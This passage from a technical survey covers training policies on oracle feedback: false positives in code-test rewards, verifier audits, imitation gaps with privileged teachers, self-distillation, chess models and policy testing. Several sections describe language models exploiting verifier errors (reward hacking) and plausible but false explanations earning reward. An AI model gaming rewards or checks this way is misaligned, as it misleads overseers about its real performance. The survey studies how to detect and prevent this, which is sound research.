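The effect was small even though the original tests accepted wrong programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests and failed the larger set, and found that 47.57% were definitely wrong (the 95% interval is wide, 36.4% to 60.5%, because the errors cluster in a few tasks). Most of the others had failed for reasons such as faulty tests in the larger set. An earlier version of the audit, which excluded fewer of these faults, put the share of wrong programs at 68.84%.

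These 2,821 programs were 8.82% of all rewarded attempts, so only about 4% of rewarded attempts were definitely wrong. This low error rate is one reason the effect was small, but Egashira and colleagues' verifiers also started with a low error rate and still did serious damage. More importantly, the share of false positives stayed flat throughout training.

This is partly because one habit earned a reward on every problem in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. Zhang's experiments offered no such general trick to learn, because a wrong program that passes the tests for one task is useless for the next. Zhang found no sign of deliberate exploits, and the untrained model already made most of the same mistakes. When both right and wrong programs in a group passed, they earned equal rewards, so the rewards did not favour the wrong ones. In about 12% of the groups where any program passed, every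 passing program was wrong, so training on those groups favoured wrong code.

For two other small models, the share of wrong programs was similar, at 45.37% and 62.78%. Zhang also trained these two for 800 steps and again found no growth in false positives, but could easily have missed a modest increase for one of them. The study doesn't show that leaky tests are safe for larger models, which may find exploits that work across many tasks. It also can't rule out harm to particular skills. On new tasks with leaky tests, the first model did 1.60 points worse after training on the original tests, but the second did 1.39 points better.

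### Checks before and during training

As with DAgger, an audit of the oracle should use the policy's own attempts. Before training, it is worth taking these steps:

- Sample several attempts per question from the starting policy and judge them with a stricter oracle. With 16 attempts per task, Zhang could predict quite well which tasks would produce false positives (the rank correlation was 0.80). Repairing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half of them. A clean result means little if few attempts passed, since a task with four passes and no false positives could still have a false-positive rate of 60%.
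- Recheck the reference answers, especially where many attempts agree on a different answer. No correction to the reward has made up for wrong ones.
- Look for what the wrongly accepted answers have in common, such as a format, a phrase, a length or an error in one direction. A property that earns rewards on many questions is more worrying than a larger number of unrelated errors. If the verifier is a language model, include answers with no real content.
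- Recheck a sample of the rejected answers. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected mathematics answers were right. Having a small language model recheck rejections added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy for 6% more time per training step, though it may also introduce false positives.

These checks can't replace monitoring, because the policy's attempts change as it learns. One verifier in the survey rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studied how to allocate a limited number of checks by a stronger verifier. It used simulations with a frozen policy to predict the results of live training, but the predictions for its first live trial failed.

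A trusted oracle should therefore score a fresh sample of the policy's attempts at regular intervals during training, separately from the reward. A sample of 400 estimates the true accuracy with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. If the training reward keeps rising while the true accuracy stalls or falls, the policy has probably found an error to exploit. A constant gap between the two is less worrying, as the leaky tests show.

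The trusted oracle can also supply some of the rewards. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using it for one step in ten meant that most runs that would have stalled were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it for every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the behavior that triggered the false positives and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. If training has already collapsed, it is safer to repair the verifier and restart from a checkpoint saved before the gap opened.

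## When the oracle and the learner see or want different things

An oracle that never makes a mistake can still train a bad policy. Its answers may depend on things the learner can't see, or they may correctly answer a slightly different question from the one we care about. The answers also run out at some point, and the policy may have to keep acting past that point.

### The imitation gap

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind a left door or a right door. The oracle sees the prize and walks straight to it. The learner can't see it from the starting point, but it can spend one step looking through a window. The prize gives a reward of 1, and looking reduces the reward by 0.1.

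All the oracle's demonstrations start from what looks to the learner like the same situation, and half of them go left. If the learner goes left with probability p, its average loss under behavioural cloning is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p).

The loss is lowest at p = ½, where it equals log 2, or about 0.69, and more data can't lower it. The learner wins half the time and earns 0.5 on average. It would earn 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 by looking first, but the oracle never looks, so training pushes the learner's probability of looking towards zero.

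DAgger doesn't solve this. If the learner happens to look, it learns from the oracle's next label to walk to the door where it saw the prize. But at the starting point, the oracle's label is always a door, never the window.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, use *imitation gap* to mean the difference between the teacher's policy and the one the student learns. They prove that a student that imitates as well as possible learns, for each observation, the average of the teacher's action probabilities over all the states that look the same to the student.

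The average of the teacher's actions can be a strange policy. In one of their examples, a goal lies at one end of a corridor, and the student can see only a short distance. Say each end is 10 steps away and the student sees one step ahead. A sensible policy picks a direction, walks until it sees the end, and turns back if the goal isn't there. It reaches the goal in 19 steps on average. A student that imitates an all-seeing teacher goes left or right at random at every step until it sees an end. On average, it takes 81 steps to see an end and 91 steps in total to reach the goal.

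In another example, one door needs a code and has a reward of 1 behind it. Of the other three doors, one has a reward of 2 and two have a penalty of 2, and only the teacher knows which is which. The student learns to open one of these three at random, for an average reward of −0.67. In experiments on this task, imitation earned −0.59 and reinforcement learning earned 0.

Weihs and colleagues train a second network to predict the teacher's action from the student's observations, which shows where imitation is possible. The student imitates the teacher where the predictions are accurate and learns mainly from rewards where they are not. This version earned an average of 1, the best possible without knowing what is behind the doors. It presumably learned from rewards to avoid the other doors, then learned the code from the teacher.

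*Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (Walsman, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls experts "impossibly good" when their extra information lets them earn more reward than any policy could without it. It gives conditions under which such an expert's advice is still enough to find the learner's own best policy, and a method that adds rewards when the advice isn't enough.

### Hints that the student never sees

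The window in the two-door example has a close counterpart in training models to answer questions about small details in large images. *Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which the teacher receives an enlarged crop of the relevant detail and the student sees the whole image. The detail typically takes up about 1% of the student's visual input and 68% of the teacher's.

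The original 4-billion-parameter model used its zoom tool on every question, while four published versions trained this way used it on only 7.1% to 58.7% of questions. The drop was partly intended, since the developers wanted models that could answer in a single pass. But the trained models had also learned to answer as confidently as the teacher without seeing what it saw. They answered yes to false claims about an image 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the original did, and they abstained less often when the relevant detail was hidden.

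Dai and colleagues added a separate reward for zooming, based on how well the area the student chose overlapped the teacher's crop. The student learned when to zoom from the questions it got wrong without zooming. Across six benchmarks, this raised accuracy by 5.49 points over the standard method, and the student again used the zoom tool on 87% of questions. The remedy depends on the crop being part of the student's own image, so that one good zoom shows the student everything the teacher saw.

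A student can't recover a worked solution so easily. In *self-distillation*, one copy of a language model sees the solution to a problem and teaches another copy that doesn't. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) first compares how a 7-billion-parameter model answers 100 fairly hard mathematics problems with and without the solution in view.

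| | Score | Average length (tokens) | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the solution | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| With the full solution | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The words of doubt are "wait", "maybe", "check" and seven others. The team then trained the student model on 800 correct answers of each kind. Its score on the AIME 2024 competition was 54.8% before training, 51.0% after training on answers written without the solution, and 20.2% after training on answers written with it. A model that is given the solution doesn't need to doubt or backtrack, so its answers don't teach the student to do either. The answers written with the solution were also about a sixth as long as the others, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much of the drop came from the missing doubts.

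By contrast, explanations of chess puzzles that Gemini wrote with access to Stockfish's solutions helped a small model considerably. That model could solve almost no puzzles beforehand, so it had little useful behavior to lose, whereas the mathematics model already solved more than half of the AIME problems by reasoning at length.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured where a teacher benefits from seeing the reference solution. When the teacher took over from a student's failed attempt, it reached the right answer 77% of the time, compared with 37% for the student itself and 32% for a teacher given an unrelated solution. Where the student's text had already passed verification, the teacher's advantage was at most 4 points. The teacher therefore helps most where the student can't see the reason for the teacher's choices.

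*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, concludes that a hint is riskier the more it presupposes the solution, because the student may memorise the hint instead of learning from it.

### Limiting what the teacher knows

In robotics and driving, the people who train the student often build the teacher too, so they can change the teacher instead. In *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024) subtract a penalty from the teacher's reward when its actions differ from those the student would choose. In one of their mazes, the shortest path runs through lava along safe cells that the student can't tell from the lava. A teacher trained without the penalty takes that path, but one trained with it walks around the lava, and the student can follow.

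In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) removed the teacher's private information. They trained two networks, one for the teacher's observations and one for the student's, to produce matching descriptions of the same situation. The teacher then learned to act from its description alone, so it could use only what both descriptions contained.

The table shows how often the student succeeded in three simulated tasks. In Corners, it has to reach one of four corners, and only the teacher knows which. In TunnelVision, it has to avoid obstacles but sees only the three cells in front of it. In CollectHealth, it has to collect the right kind of object.

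| Training method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| Penalty on the teacher | 37% | 74% | 49% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% |

In the first two tasks, students with an over-informed teacher did much worse than students with no teacher. When the team gave the students the teacher's observations, every method came close to the teacher's performance, which confirms that the missing information caused the failures.

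In RAIL, rewards must not change the descriptions. When Mammadov and colleagues let rewards change them, the teacher's private information leaked back in and success in Corners fell to 28%. In the normal version, a separate network correctly predicted the target corner from the teacher's description 25.4% of the time, no better than chance. The method needs pairs of observations from the same moment, which a simulator can supply but old recordings may not.

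The teacher can be a rule-based program instead of a trained network. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) rewrote the rules of one such program, which supervises student driving policies in the CARLA simulator. The original program braked for pedestrians that the student's cameras couldn't see and left small safety margins because it knew every vehicle's exact speed. The new version ignores road users outside the cameras' view, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room at junctions.

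The same student network, trained on the same amount of data, improved its driving score from 22.5 to 34.1 on routes of about 2 kilometres, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on routes of about 150 metres. The score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. The driving program's own score didn't change, so comparing the two versions by their own performance would not have shown which was the better teacher.

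Private information can still speed up the teacher's training if it doesn't directly influence the teacher's actions. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), which trains legged robots to cross obstacles, gives this information only to the critic, a network that estimates future rewards during training. The part of the teacher that chooses actions receives only what the student could work out from its own sensors.

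If the hidden information stays the same and early mistakes are recoverable, a student can sometimes catch up with the expert as its observations gradually reveal that information. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) shows that, under such conditions, a student trained on its own attempts can match or nearly match the expert's average performance over time.

Randomness makes this harder because it keeps changing the hidden state. In simulated walking tasks, *To Distill or Decide?* found that DAgger with an all-seeing teacher beat reinforcement learning when the robot's motors worked perfectly, but reinforcement learning overtook it as motor noise increased. The paper also found that training the teacher with more noise than the real task contained could produce a better student. Such a teacher probably acts more consistently across similar states, so it matters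 less if the student confuses them.

### Blindness to repeated positions

The ChessBench student network of Ruoss and colleagues receives only the current position and a few counters, not the game's earlier positions. It therefore can't tell whether a position has occurred three times, which can end the game in a draw.

The team added a check outside the network. If a move would bring about a third repetition, the program sets its win percentage to 50%. If the network gives a repeating move 97% and the next-best move 90%, the program now plays the second one and keeps its winning chances. In a lost position where every other move is worth 10%, the rule makes repetition the best choice. But the check looks only one move ahead, so the program can still enter a position where its opponent can force a repetition.

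Both Stockfish and the student network would have needed the earlier moves. Each position in the dataset has a single value, so the labels couldn't depend on the game's history even if the network had seen it.

### Best play and human play

An engine estimates the result of a move when both sides play their best afterwards, but the best practical choice against a person may be different. Suppose one move leads to a simple draw, worth 0.5, while another loses if the opponent finds one difficult reply and wins otherwise. A perfect solver would recommend the draw, because the second move is worth 0 under best play. But if this opponent would find the reply only 20% of the time, the second move is worth 0.8 against them.

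Leela's piece-odds versions are built for the second kind of calculation. They start the game without a knight, a rook or even the queen. Such a position is almost certainly lost against best play, so assuming best play gives an engine little basis for choosing one move over another. The odds versions' calculations assume a weaker opponent who will make mistakes, and these versions tend to avoid exchanges that would simplify the game.

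Estimating what a person would play requires a model of human play. The best-known such models in chess are the Maia networks, which learn from human games to predict the move a player of a given rating will choose. *Matilda* (2026), which combines such predictions with an engine's search, describes how the original Maia used a separate network for each rating band, while Maia-2 uses one network for all levels. Maia-3, the successor to Maia-2, uses the Chessformer design of Monroe and colleagues.

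The standard measure for these models is the share of positions in which the model predicts the move the person played. Predicting a blunder counts as correct if the person blundered, so an engine could be excellent at chess and still score poorly.

Predicting a particular player is harder than predicting a typical one. Adapting Maia to an individual raised its accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points but required at least 5,000 of that person's games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes a later method that starts from similar players and needs only about 20 games from the individual.

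*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) presents Allie, a model that predicts a person's moves, how long they will think, and when they will resign. Allie learned only from human games, without engine labels. It matched the human move in 55.7% of positions, compared with 51.6% for Maia.

Imitating strong players' moves did not make Allie equally strong. Without search, it scored only 11.1% against players rated above 2400. The team then added search and let Allie search longer where it predicted a person would think longer. Against opponents from beginner to expert, its playing strength then differed from theirs by 49 points on average, compared with 80 when the same amount of search was spread evenly and 127 without search. These figures come from 7,483 games against 2,412 people, all of whom knew they were playing a program.

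Allie also learned to predict who would win from any position. Its predictions were about as accurate as Stockfish's and occasionally better, perhaps because it was given the players' ratings. A position that is even under best play may strongly favor an expert playing a beginner.

A chess tutor needs both an engine to identify the mistake in a player's move and a model of human play to estimate whether players at that level tend to make it. Neither can determine which mistake is most worth discussing, because that depends on what the player wants to learn.

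### Analysis that people value

One proposed research problem in AI alignment is to train a chess analyst that explains why top engines and grandmasters play their moves. It would succeed if top players rated its analysis as highly as the best human analysis. The analyst may use an engine during training but may not learn from analysis by anyone rated above some level N.

Researchers could make the problem harder by lowering N or by limiting how many positions the engine may examine per move. An even harder version requires the same training method to produce a world-class analyst for another game, such as Go, without significant changes.

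The restriction on human analysis matters because without it, a model could copy how experts write. When N is low, the model has to connect the engine's superhuman play to ideas that people understand, and no text in its training data does that at the required level. This resembles the problem of supervising an AI that is more capable than its supervisors.

It is hard to tell a true explanation from one that merely sounds like what a person would say. If the reward is based on how top players rate explanations, a plausible but false reason may score as well as the real one. False explanations are easier to detect in chess than in most subjects. If the analyst writes that a move works only because Black's knight is badly placed, we can put the knight on a better square and use the engine to check whether the move still works. We can't test a remark that a position is "uncomfortable to play"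 in this way.

The chess model QUEEN is a partial solution, but a language model graded its explanations, so we don't know how highly top players would rate them.

### Outside the oracle's range

A seven-piece tablebase has no entry for a position with eight pieces, and Lean can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving. A policy trained on their answers will still produce an output in such cases, often with no sign that the output is a guess. A program can count the pieces and warn when a position is outside the tablebase, but the limits of a dataset are easier to overlook.

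Maia-3's training data leaves out moves made after a player's clock has fallen below 30 seconds, because rushed moves are less predictable. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) compared Maia-3 with a new model that is given the time remaining. The new model's move-prediction accuracy was 1.34 percentage points higher overall and 4.92 points higher when time was critically short.

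That larger gap may come from the new model's training on rushed moves, its access to the clock, or both. Shuffling the clock information removed 4.3 of the 4.92 points, so the new model relies on the clock. But the test doesn't show how well Maia-3 would have done if it had trained on rushed moves without seeing the clock.

Training scores may not reveal that a model will do poorly on unfamiliar problems. In the self-distillation study, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a large set of mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with a teacher that saw a shortened solution. The two versions reached similar training scores, but on AIME 2024 the GRPO version stayed roughly level while the self-distilled version got steadily worse. In chemistry, self-distillation had improved results quickly. The researchers attribute the difference to how varied the problems are, because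 confident shortcuts work well on a narrow set of problems but fail on unfamiliar ones.

Other skills do carry over. Mammadov and colleagues kept the part of their student that interprets observations and trained only a new teacher for a second task in the same environment. The student could then perform that task without further training, at least as well as a student trained on it directly by reinforcement learning. Dai and colleagues' larger model had not trained on satellite images, but on average it matched a model that specialised in them.

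These tasks all have answers that someone can check, so they are weak evidence about tasks that don't. Chess commentary is closer to such a task, and the results there are mixed. Rewarding the claims that Stockfish could check may have improved the analysis as a whole, but QUEEN's writing remained much weaker than its play.

The image models are clearer evidence against transfer. They were trained on questions with known answers, where abstaining is never the right response, and became less likely to abstain when they couldn't see the evidence. A test with only answerable questions would not have shown this change.

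## Testing the trained policy against the oracle

To test a finished policy, we can record its decisions and compare each one with the oracle's evaluation. Four measures summarise the comparison:

- The *oracle-match rate* is the share of decisions that the oracle also rates best, including ties.
- The *value lost* by a decision is V(s) − Q(s, a), the oracle's state-value minus its action-value for the chosen action, so a match loses nothing.
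- The *first mistake* is the point in a run where the policy first departs from the oracle's best actions.
- The *share of flawless runs* is the share of complete games or tasks with no such departure.

The match rate counts trivial and disastrous disagreements equally. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by accepting every action whose value is within a set margin of the best. A wider margin gives a better score, so testers should report the margin they use.

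A game published by Kong and colleagues shows how the measures differ. Their self-play program played both sides of Connect Four and matched the solver on 31 of 39 moves (79%), including the last 17. Of the eight mismatches, three only made a win slower or a loss quicker, and the other five changed the result under best play. The table counts a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0 for the player who moved.

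| Move | Player | Best available result | Result after the move | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Win | Loss | 1 |
| 10 | Second | Win | Draw | ½ |
| 11 | First | Draw | Loss | ½ |
| 14 | Second | Win | Draw | ½ |
| 22 | Second | Draw | Loss | ½ |

The first player started in a won position, lost 1.5 points of value, regained 1.5 through the second player's mistakes, and won. The final result therefore doesn't show any of the five mistakes. Similar reversals happened in other games too. Across 60 games, the player to move was in a lost position 814 times and went on to win in 117 of those cases (14%).

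In a task without an opponent, the losses add up to the gap between the policy's result and the best possible one. If chance plays no part, Q(s, a) is the reward r for the action plus V(s′), the value of the next state, so the value lost is V(s) − r − V(s′). When we add this up over a whole run, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the value at the start minus the total reward. A policy that loses 0.002 per decision over 100 decisions therefore ends 0.2 below the best result. With chance, the same is true on average. The decisions have to come from the policy's own runs, because the values don't cancel across unrelated states.

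### Connect Four and Chomp

The self-play program played no flawless games of Connect Four in 60. Flawless games are very unlikely at a match rate of 78.5%, because each game lasts about 36 moves. If mistakes were independent, the chance of a flawless game would be 0.785³⁶, or about 0.02%, and the match rate would have to be about 98% for half the games to be flawless.

To train a second version on the solver's best moves, Kong and colleagues added a solver loss to the usual losses for predicting the search's preferred moves and the game's result:

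L = L_policy + L_value + λL_solver.

The number λ sets the weight of the solver's labels in training. For each labelled position, the training target q(a) gives every best move a weight of 1.001 and every other legal move 0.001, then scales the weights to add up to 1. If two of seven legal moves are best, each gets 49.9% and each of the others gets 0.05%. The solver loss is −Σ q(a) log p(a), where p(a) is the network's probability for move a. The target treats tied moves equally, unlike a single best-move label. The search does not use the solver.

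The table compares the two versions. The fourth column gives the average number of moves before the first mistake, leaving out flawless games. The last column gives the results of a separate test on positions reached by random moves.

| Game and training | Match rate in games | Flawless games | Moves before first mistake | Correct in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, self-play | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 0.9 | 33 of 56 |
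| Connect Four, solver loss | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 5.3 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp 9×10, self-play | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 0 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10, solver loss | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 11.9 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11, self-play | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 0 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp 10×11, solver loss | 100% | 60 of 60 | None | 29 of 35 |

In Connect Four, the solver loss mainly postponed the first mistake, and the longest run of correct moves in a game stayed at 17 on average. The gains were much larger in Chomp, perhaps because a correct move often removes a large part of the board and leaves a simpler position. Showing the network the last three positions instead of one did not help in Chomp.

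The flawless games on the 10-by-11 board tested only a narrow range of decisions. In Chomp, a player in a lost position has no best move, so the test doesn't grade that player's moves. Because the first player always left the second in a lost position, all 793 graded decisions were the first player's. Random moves lead to positions that a perfect first player never reaches, and there the program got 29 of 35 decisions right (95% confidence interval about 67% to 92%).

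On the 9-by-10 board, the program got all 34 random positions right but made a mistake in 26 of 60 games. These results are compatible because a program with 94.8% accuracy would get all 34 positions right about 16% of the time, so the random sample was too small to reveal the weakness.

Testing only on square boards would have been even more misleading. In sample games on 9-by-9 and 10-by-10 boards, the original self-play program found the solver's move on every winning turn. A player can win on a square board by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves two equal arms, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. The recorded games follow this rule. On other rectangular boards the arms have different lengths and the rule fails, so a tester who tried only square boards could have wrongly concluded that self-play had mastered Chomp.

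A result holds only for the kind of states in the sample, so it helps to report results separately for the policy's own games, games against other opponents, and random positions. The number of training runs also matters because games played by the same network are likely to share mistakes, and each set of 60 games came from only three runs.

### A statistical certificate for a controller

A machine's controller faces a continuous range of states, so nobody can test them all. A network that imitates the controller also loses the original's guarantees of stability and safety, unless the method is designed to preserve them (Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues, 2023, *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control*). *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018) gives a method that preserves them with high probability.

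They first design a controller that provably keeps the machine stable and within its limits even if every command is off by up to η. A network then learns to imitate it. The test of the network works like this:

1. Draw a starting state at random.
2. Let the network steer a simulation of the machine until it is close to the target, where a simple backup controller can provably finish the job.
3. At every step, compute the command that the original controller would have given.
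4. Pass the run only if the network's command was within η of the controller's at every step.

Every run that passes is safe, because the controller's proof covers errors as large as the test allows. Some failing runs may also be safe, so the pass rate is a lower bound on the share of safe runs.

Let p be the true pass rate and p̂ the observed rate in n independent runs. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the chance that the two are far apart:

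P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

If we accept a risk δ of being wrong, we can set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for the number of runs:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) at 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), this gives n = 5.298/0.0002, or about 26,500 runs. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs, while raising the confidence to 99.9% at the original margin increases it only to about 38,000. Here n is the number of runs, not steps, because the steps within a run depend on one another.

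Hertneck and colleagues applied the test to a simulated chemical reactor. Of 34,980 runs, 99.87% passed. After subtracting the margin of 0.87 percentage points, they concluded with 99% confidence that the network keeps the reactor stable and within its limits from at least 99% of starting states. The whole procedure, including training, took roughly 500 hours on a four-core computer. The network needed 3 milliseconds per command, compared with 710 for the controller.

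Hoeffding's inequality requires more runs than necessary when almost every run passes. As with randomly drawn software tests, a long series of passes without a failure is strong evidence. If the policy passed only 99% of the time, the chance of 459 passes in a row would be 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or just under 1%. So 459 runs without a failure support the same conclusion as the reactor test, as do 662 runs with one failure.

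The same reasoning works for measurements such as temperature or delay. With 99% confidence, at most 1% of future runs will be worse than the worst of 459 test runs. *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers* (2019) develops these more general tests and lets a tester discard a fixed number of the worst runs, which makes the bound less sensitive to a few extreme cases.

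The reactor certificate depends on several assumptions:

- The simulation matches the real machine.
- The test's starting states are independent draws from the same distribution as those in use. The certificate allows 1% of starts to fail, and an opponent or an unusual week could produce mostly those.
- The original controller really tolerates errors up to η. The proof requires, among other things, that a small change in a command has a limited effect on the next state, and that the controller can steer nearby paths towards each other.
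- The tester has fixed the number of runs in advance. Hertneck and colleagues' procedure adds runs if the first test fails, and retrains the network if the failures continue. Each further attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Ten attempts at 99% confidence could carry a total risk of up to 10%, and reducing it to 1% would take about 38,000 runs per attempt instead of 26,500.

A later application shows how demanding these assumptions are. In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, Benazet, Ricca and colleagues (2025) applied the test to a network for a power tool. Of 35,000 simulated runs, 97.99% stayed within 2% of the controller's output, which puts the probability of staying within that margin at no less than 97.1%, with 99% confidence. On the real tool, however, a spring angle that should have been 0.20 radians at each impact settled at about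 0.16. The team attributes this to a mismatch between the model and the tool. The certificate doesn't cover such errors because the network and the controller both relied on the same model.

In *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2020) did allow for model errors. They measured how far a real robot arm deviated from its model, subtracted that from the error the controller could tolerate, and required the network's error to stay within the remainder. The network met this limit at only about 90% of sampled points. If errors were independent, only 12% of 20-step runs would meet it at every step, so the team could not certify whole runs. They report no failures in their experiments with the arm, although its commands sometimes exceeded the acceleration limits.

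### When the policy may be better than the oracle

These tests assume the oracle is correct. If the oracle is a chess engine or a language model, it will be wrong in some of the disagreements, and the share of disagreements where it is wrong grows as the policy improves.

Suppose each question has two possible answers and the oracle is right 99% of the time. A policy is right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of the oracle's. Only the policy is wrong on 0.05 × 0.99 = 4.95% of questions, and only the oracle is wrong on 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95%, so they disagree on 5.90%. The oracle is wrong in 0.95/5.90, or 16%, of the disagreements. The table repeats the calculation for better policies.

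| Policy's accuracy | Oracle-match rate | Oracle at fault in disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.1% | 16% |
| 99% | 98.0% | 50% |
| 99.5% | 98.5% | 67% |
| 100% | 99.0% | 100% |

Even a perfect policy matches this oracle only 99% of the time. As policies approach that ceiling, small differences in their match rates become hard to interpret. The last two policies differ by half a percentage point, and reliably telling them apart would take tens of thousands of test questions.

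If the errors are independent, we can calculate the policy's accuracy x from its match rate m:

x = (m − 0.01) / 0.98

This is the same calculation as the backward correction for a noisy reward. But a policy that learned from the oracle probably shares some of its errors. Suppose it has copied all of them and makes its own mistakes on another 0.5% of questions. The policy is then wrong in every disagreement, and its match rate is 99.5%, higher than a perfect policy's 99%, although its true accuracy is only 98.5%.

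To settle a disagreement, we need evidence that doesn't depend on the oracle's original answer. An exact solver is best where it covers the question. For a chess position with too many pieces for an exact solver, a tester can give the engine far more time, use an unrelated engine, or have strong programs play out both moves many times. A longer search by the same engine is the weakest of these, because the Go program KataGo still made some mistakes after very long searches. If people judge the disagreement, they should see the two answers without knowing which came from the oracle.

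With many disagreements, a random sample is enough. The tester also needs a random sample of agreements, because shared errors can only be there. Suppose a policy matches the oracle on 94.1% of questions. A stronger reference finds that the policy was right in 16% of the disagreements and that both were wrong in 2 of 400 agreements. The policy's estimated accuracy is then

0.941 × 0.995 + 0.059 × 0.16 = 94.6%.

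The estimate of shared errors is rough. Two errors in 400 are compatible with a true rate of nearly 2%, which would lower the policy's accuracy to about 93%.

### Tools that search for failures

A random sample can estimate how often a policy fails, but it is a slow way to find rare failures. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, present an open-source tool that connects different testing methods to common simulators. They explain the main methods with a policy that has to land a spaceship:

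- *Search-based testing* looks for starting conditions that make the policy fail, such as a high altitude with little fuel. It keeps the most promising cases and varies them.
- *Metamorphic testing* changes the situation in a way that should have a predictable effect. If gravity doubles, for example, the policy should use more thrust. This works without an oracle for the right action, and the consistency checks on chess engines are of the same kind.
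- *Adversarial testing* gives the policy misleading observations, such as a false altitude reading that makes it fire the engines too late.

Search-based testing can waste effort on cases that no policy could solve. For example, a spaceship with no fuel will crash whatever the policy does, and every move loses in a lost chess position. In a solved game, the tester can use the solver to discard such cases immediately. In other domains, the tester needs other evidence that a case is solvable.

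In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) get this evidence from other policies. They trained more than 100 policies on each of four simplified Atari games and used 15 of the strongest to select test cases. Each case is a game state and the random seed that determines what happens next, so every policy faces the same situation. A policy fails if its game ends within ten steps.

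A case's difficulty score is the share of the 15 policies that fail it, or 0 if all of them fail. If 12 fail and 3 succeed, the score is 0.8. Of the failures that ordinary search methods found for a single policy, at least one other policy could solve about 40% to 90%, depending on the game and method. The team suspects that many of the rest were impossible. But all 15 policies could also fail a solvable case because they share a weakness, and this method would discard that case, while an exact solver would keep it.

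The usual search methods can also produce tests that are specific to one policy. When the team used the tool MDPFuzz to collect one policy's failures in Breakout, 20 other strong policies failed only 23.5% of the solvable cases, compared with 87.7% in Space Invaders. Selecting cases by the difficulty score raised the failure rates by about 5 to 17 percentage points across the four games. Selecting cases this way is useful for a developer who retrains a policy many times and wants tests that stay relevant.

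Because the hardest cases may all be variations on one problem, the team sorted the cases by how differently the policies behaved and how confident they were, and kept only the hardest of each kind. In Space Invaders, the resulting tests led to about 31 different game states per case, compared with 2.3 when the team took the 2,500 hardest cases. In Breakout, sorting did not increase the variety.

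A 90% failure rate on a test suite built by searching for difficult cases doesn't mean that the policy usually fails. If developers add the failing cases to the training data, they need to run a new search to test the next version.

### Consulting the oracle during operation

If testing shows where a policy tends to fail, the policy can defer to the oracle on those decisions. This helps only if the oracle is more reliable on them. In the earlier example, a policy that was right 99.5% of the time would get worse by deferring to an oracle that was right 99% of the time, since the oracle was wrong in two out of three disagreements.

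The system also has to detect when to query the oracle. Ramakrishnan and colleagues studied policies that lack the information needed to distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones. In one experiment, a simulated bird flies between pipes, and flying high is good near steel pipes but very bad near copper ones. The policy can't distinguish the two. The team used feedback from an oracle to train a classifier that predicts *blind spots*, the states in which the policy's action might be unacceptable. During operation, the policy queries the oracle for an action in those states.

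The oracle's feedback is hard to interpret because each state the policy sees may correspond to several real situations. One unacceptable action proves that the state is a blind spot, but even a hundred acceptable actions don't prove that it is safe, because the next situation may be one where the policy's action is unacceptable. Demonstrations are also hard to interpret because they show only what the oracle would do, and a different action by the policy may still have been acceptable.

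The table shows the results when the oracle accepted all but the more costly mistakes.

| When the policy asks | Share of decisions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 12.7 |
| Never | 0% | −316.2 |
| Classifier trained on corrections of the policy | 14% | −125.4 |
| Classifier trained on demonstrations, every difference counted as a mistake | 23% | −186.5 |
| Classifier trained on demonstrations, harmless differences removed | 5% | −373.5 |

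With corrections, asking the oracle about 14% of decisions closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking. The classifier in the last row had cleaner labels but did worse than never asking. In the demonstrations, the oracle flew low well before it reached a copper pipe. Flying higher was still harmless at that point, so the classifier learned that those states were safe. The policy then flew high without asking and reached dangerous states that no demonstration had covered.

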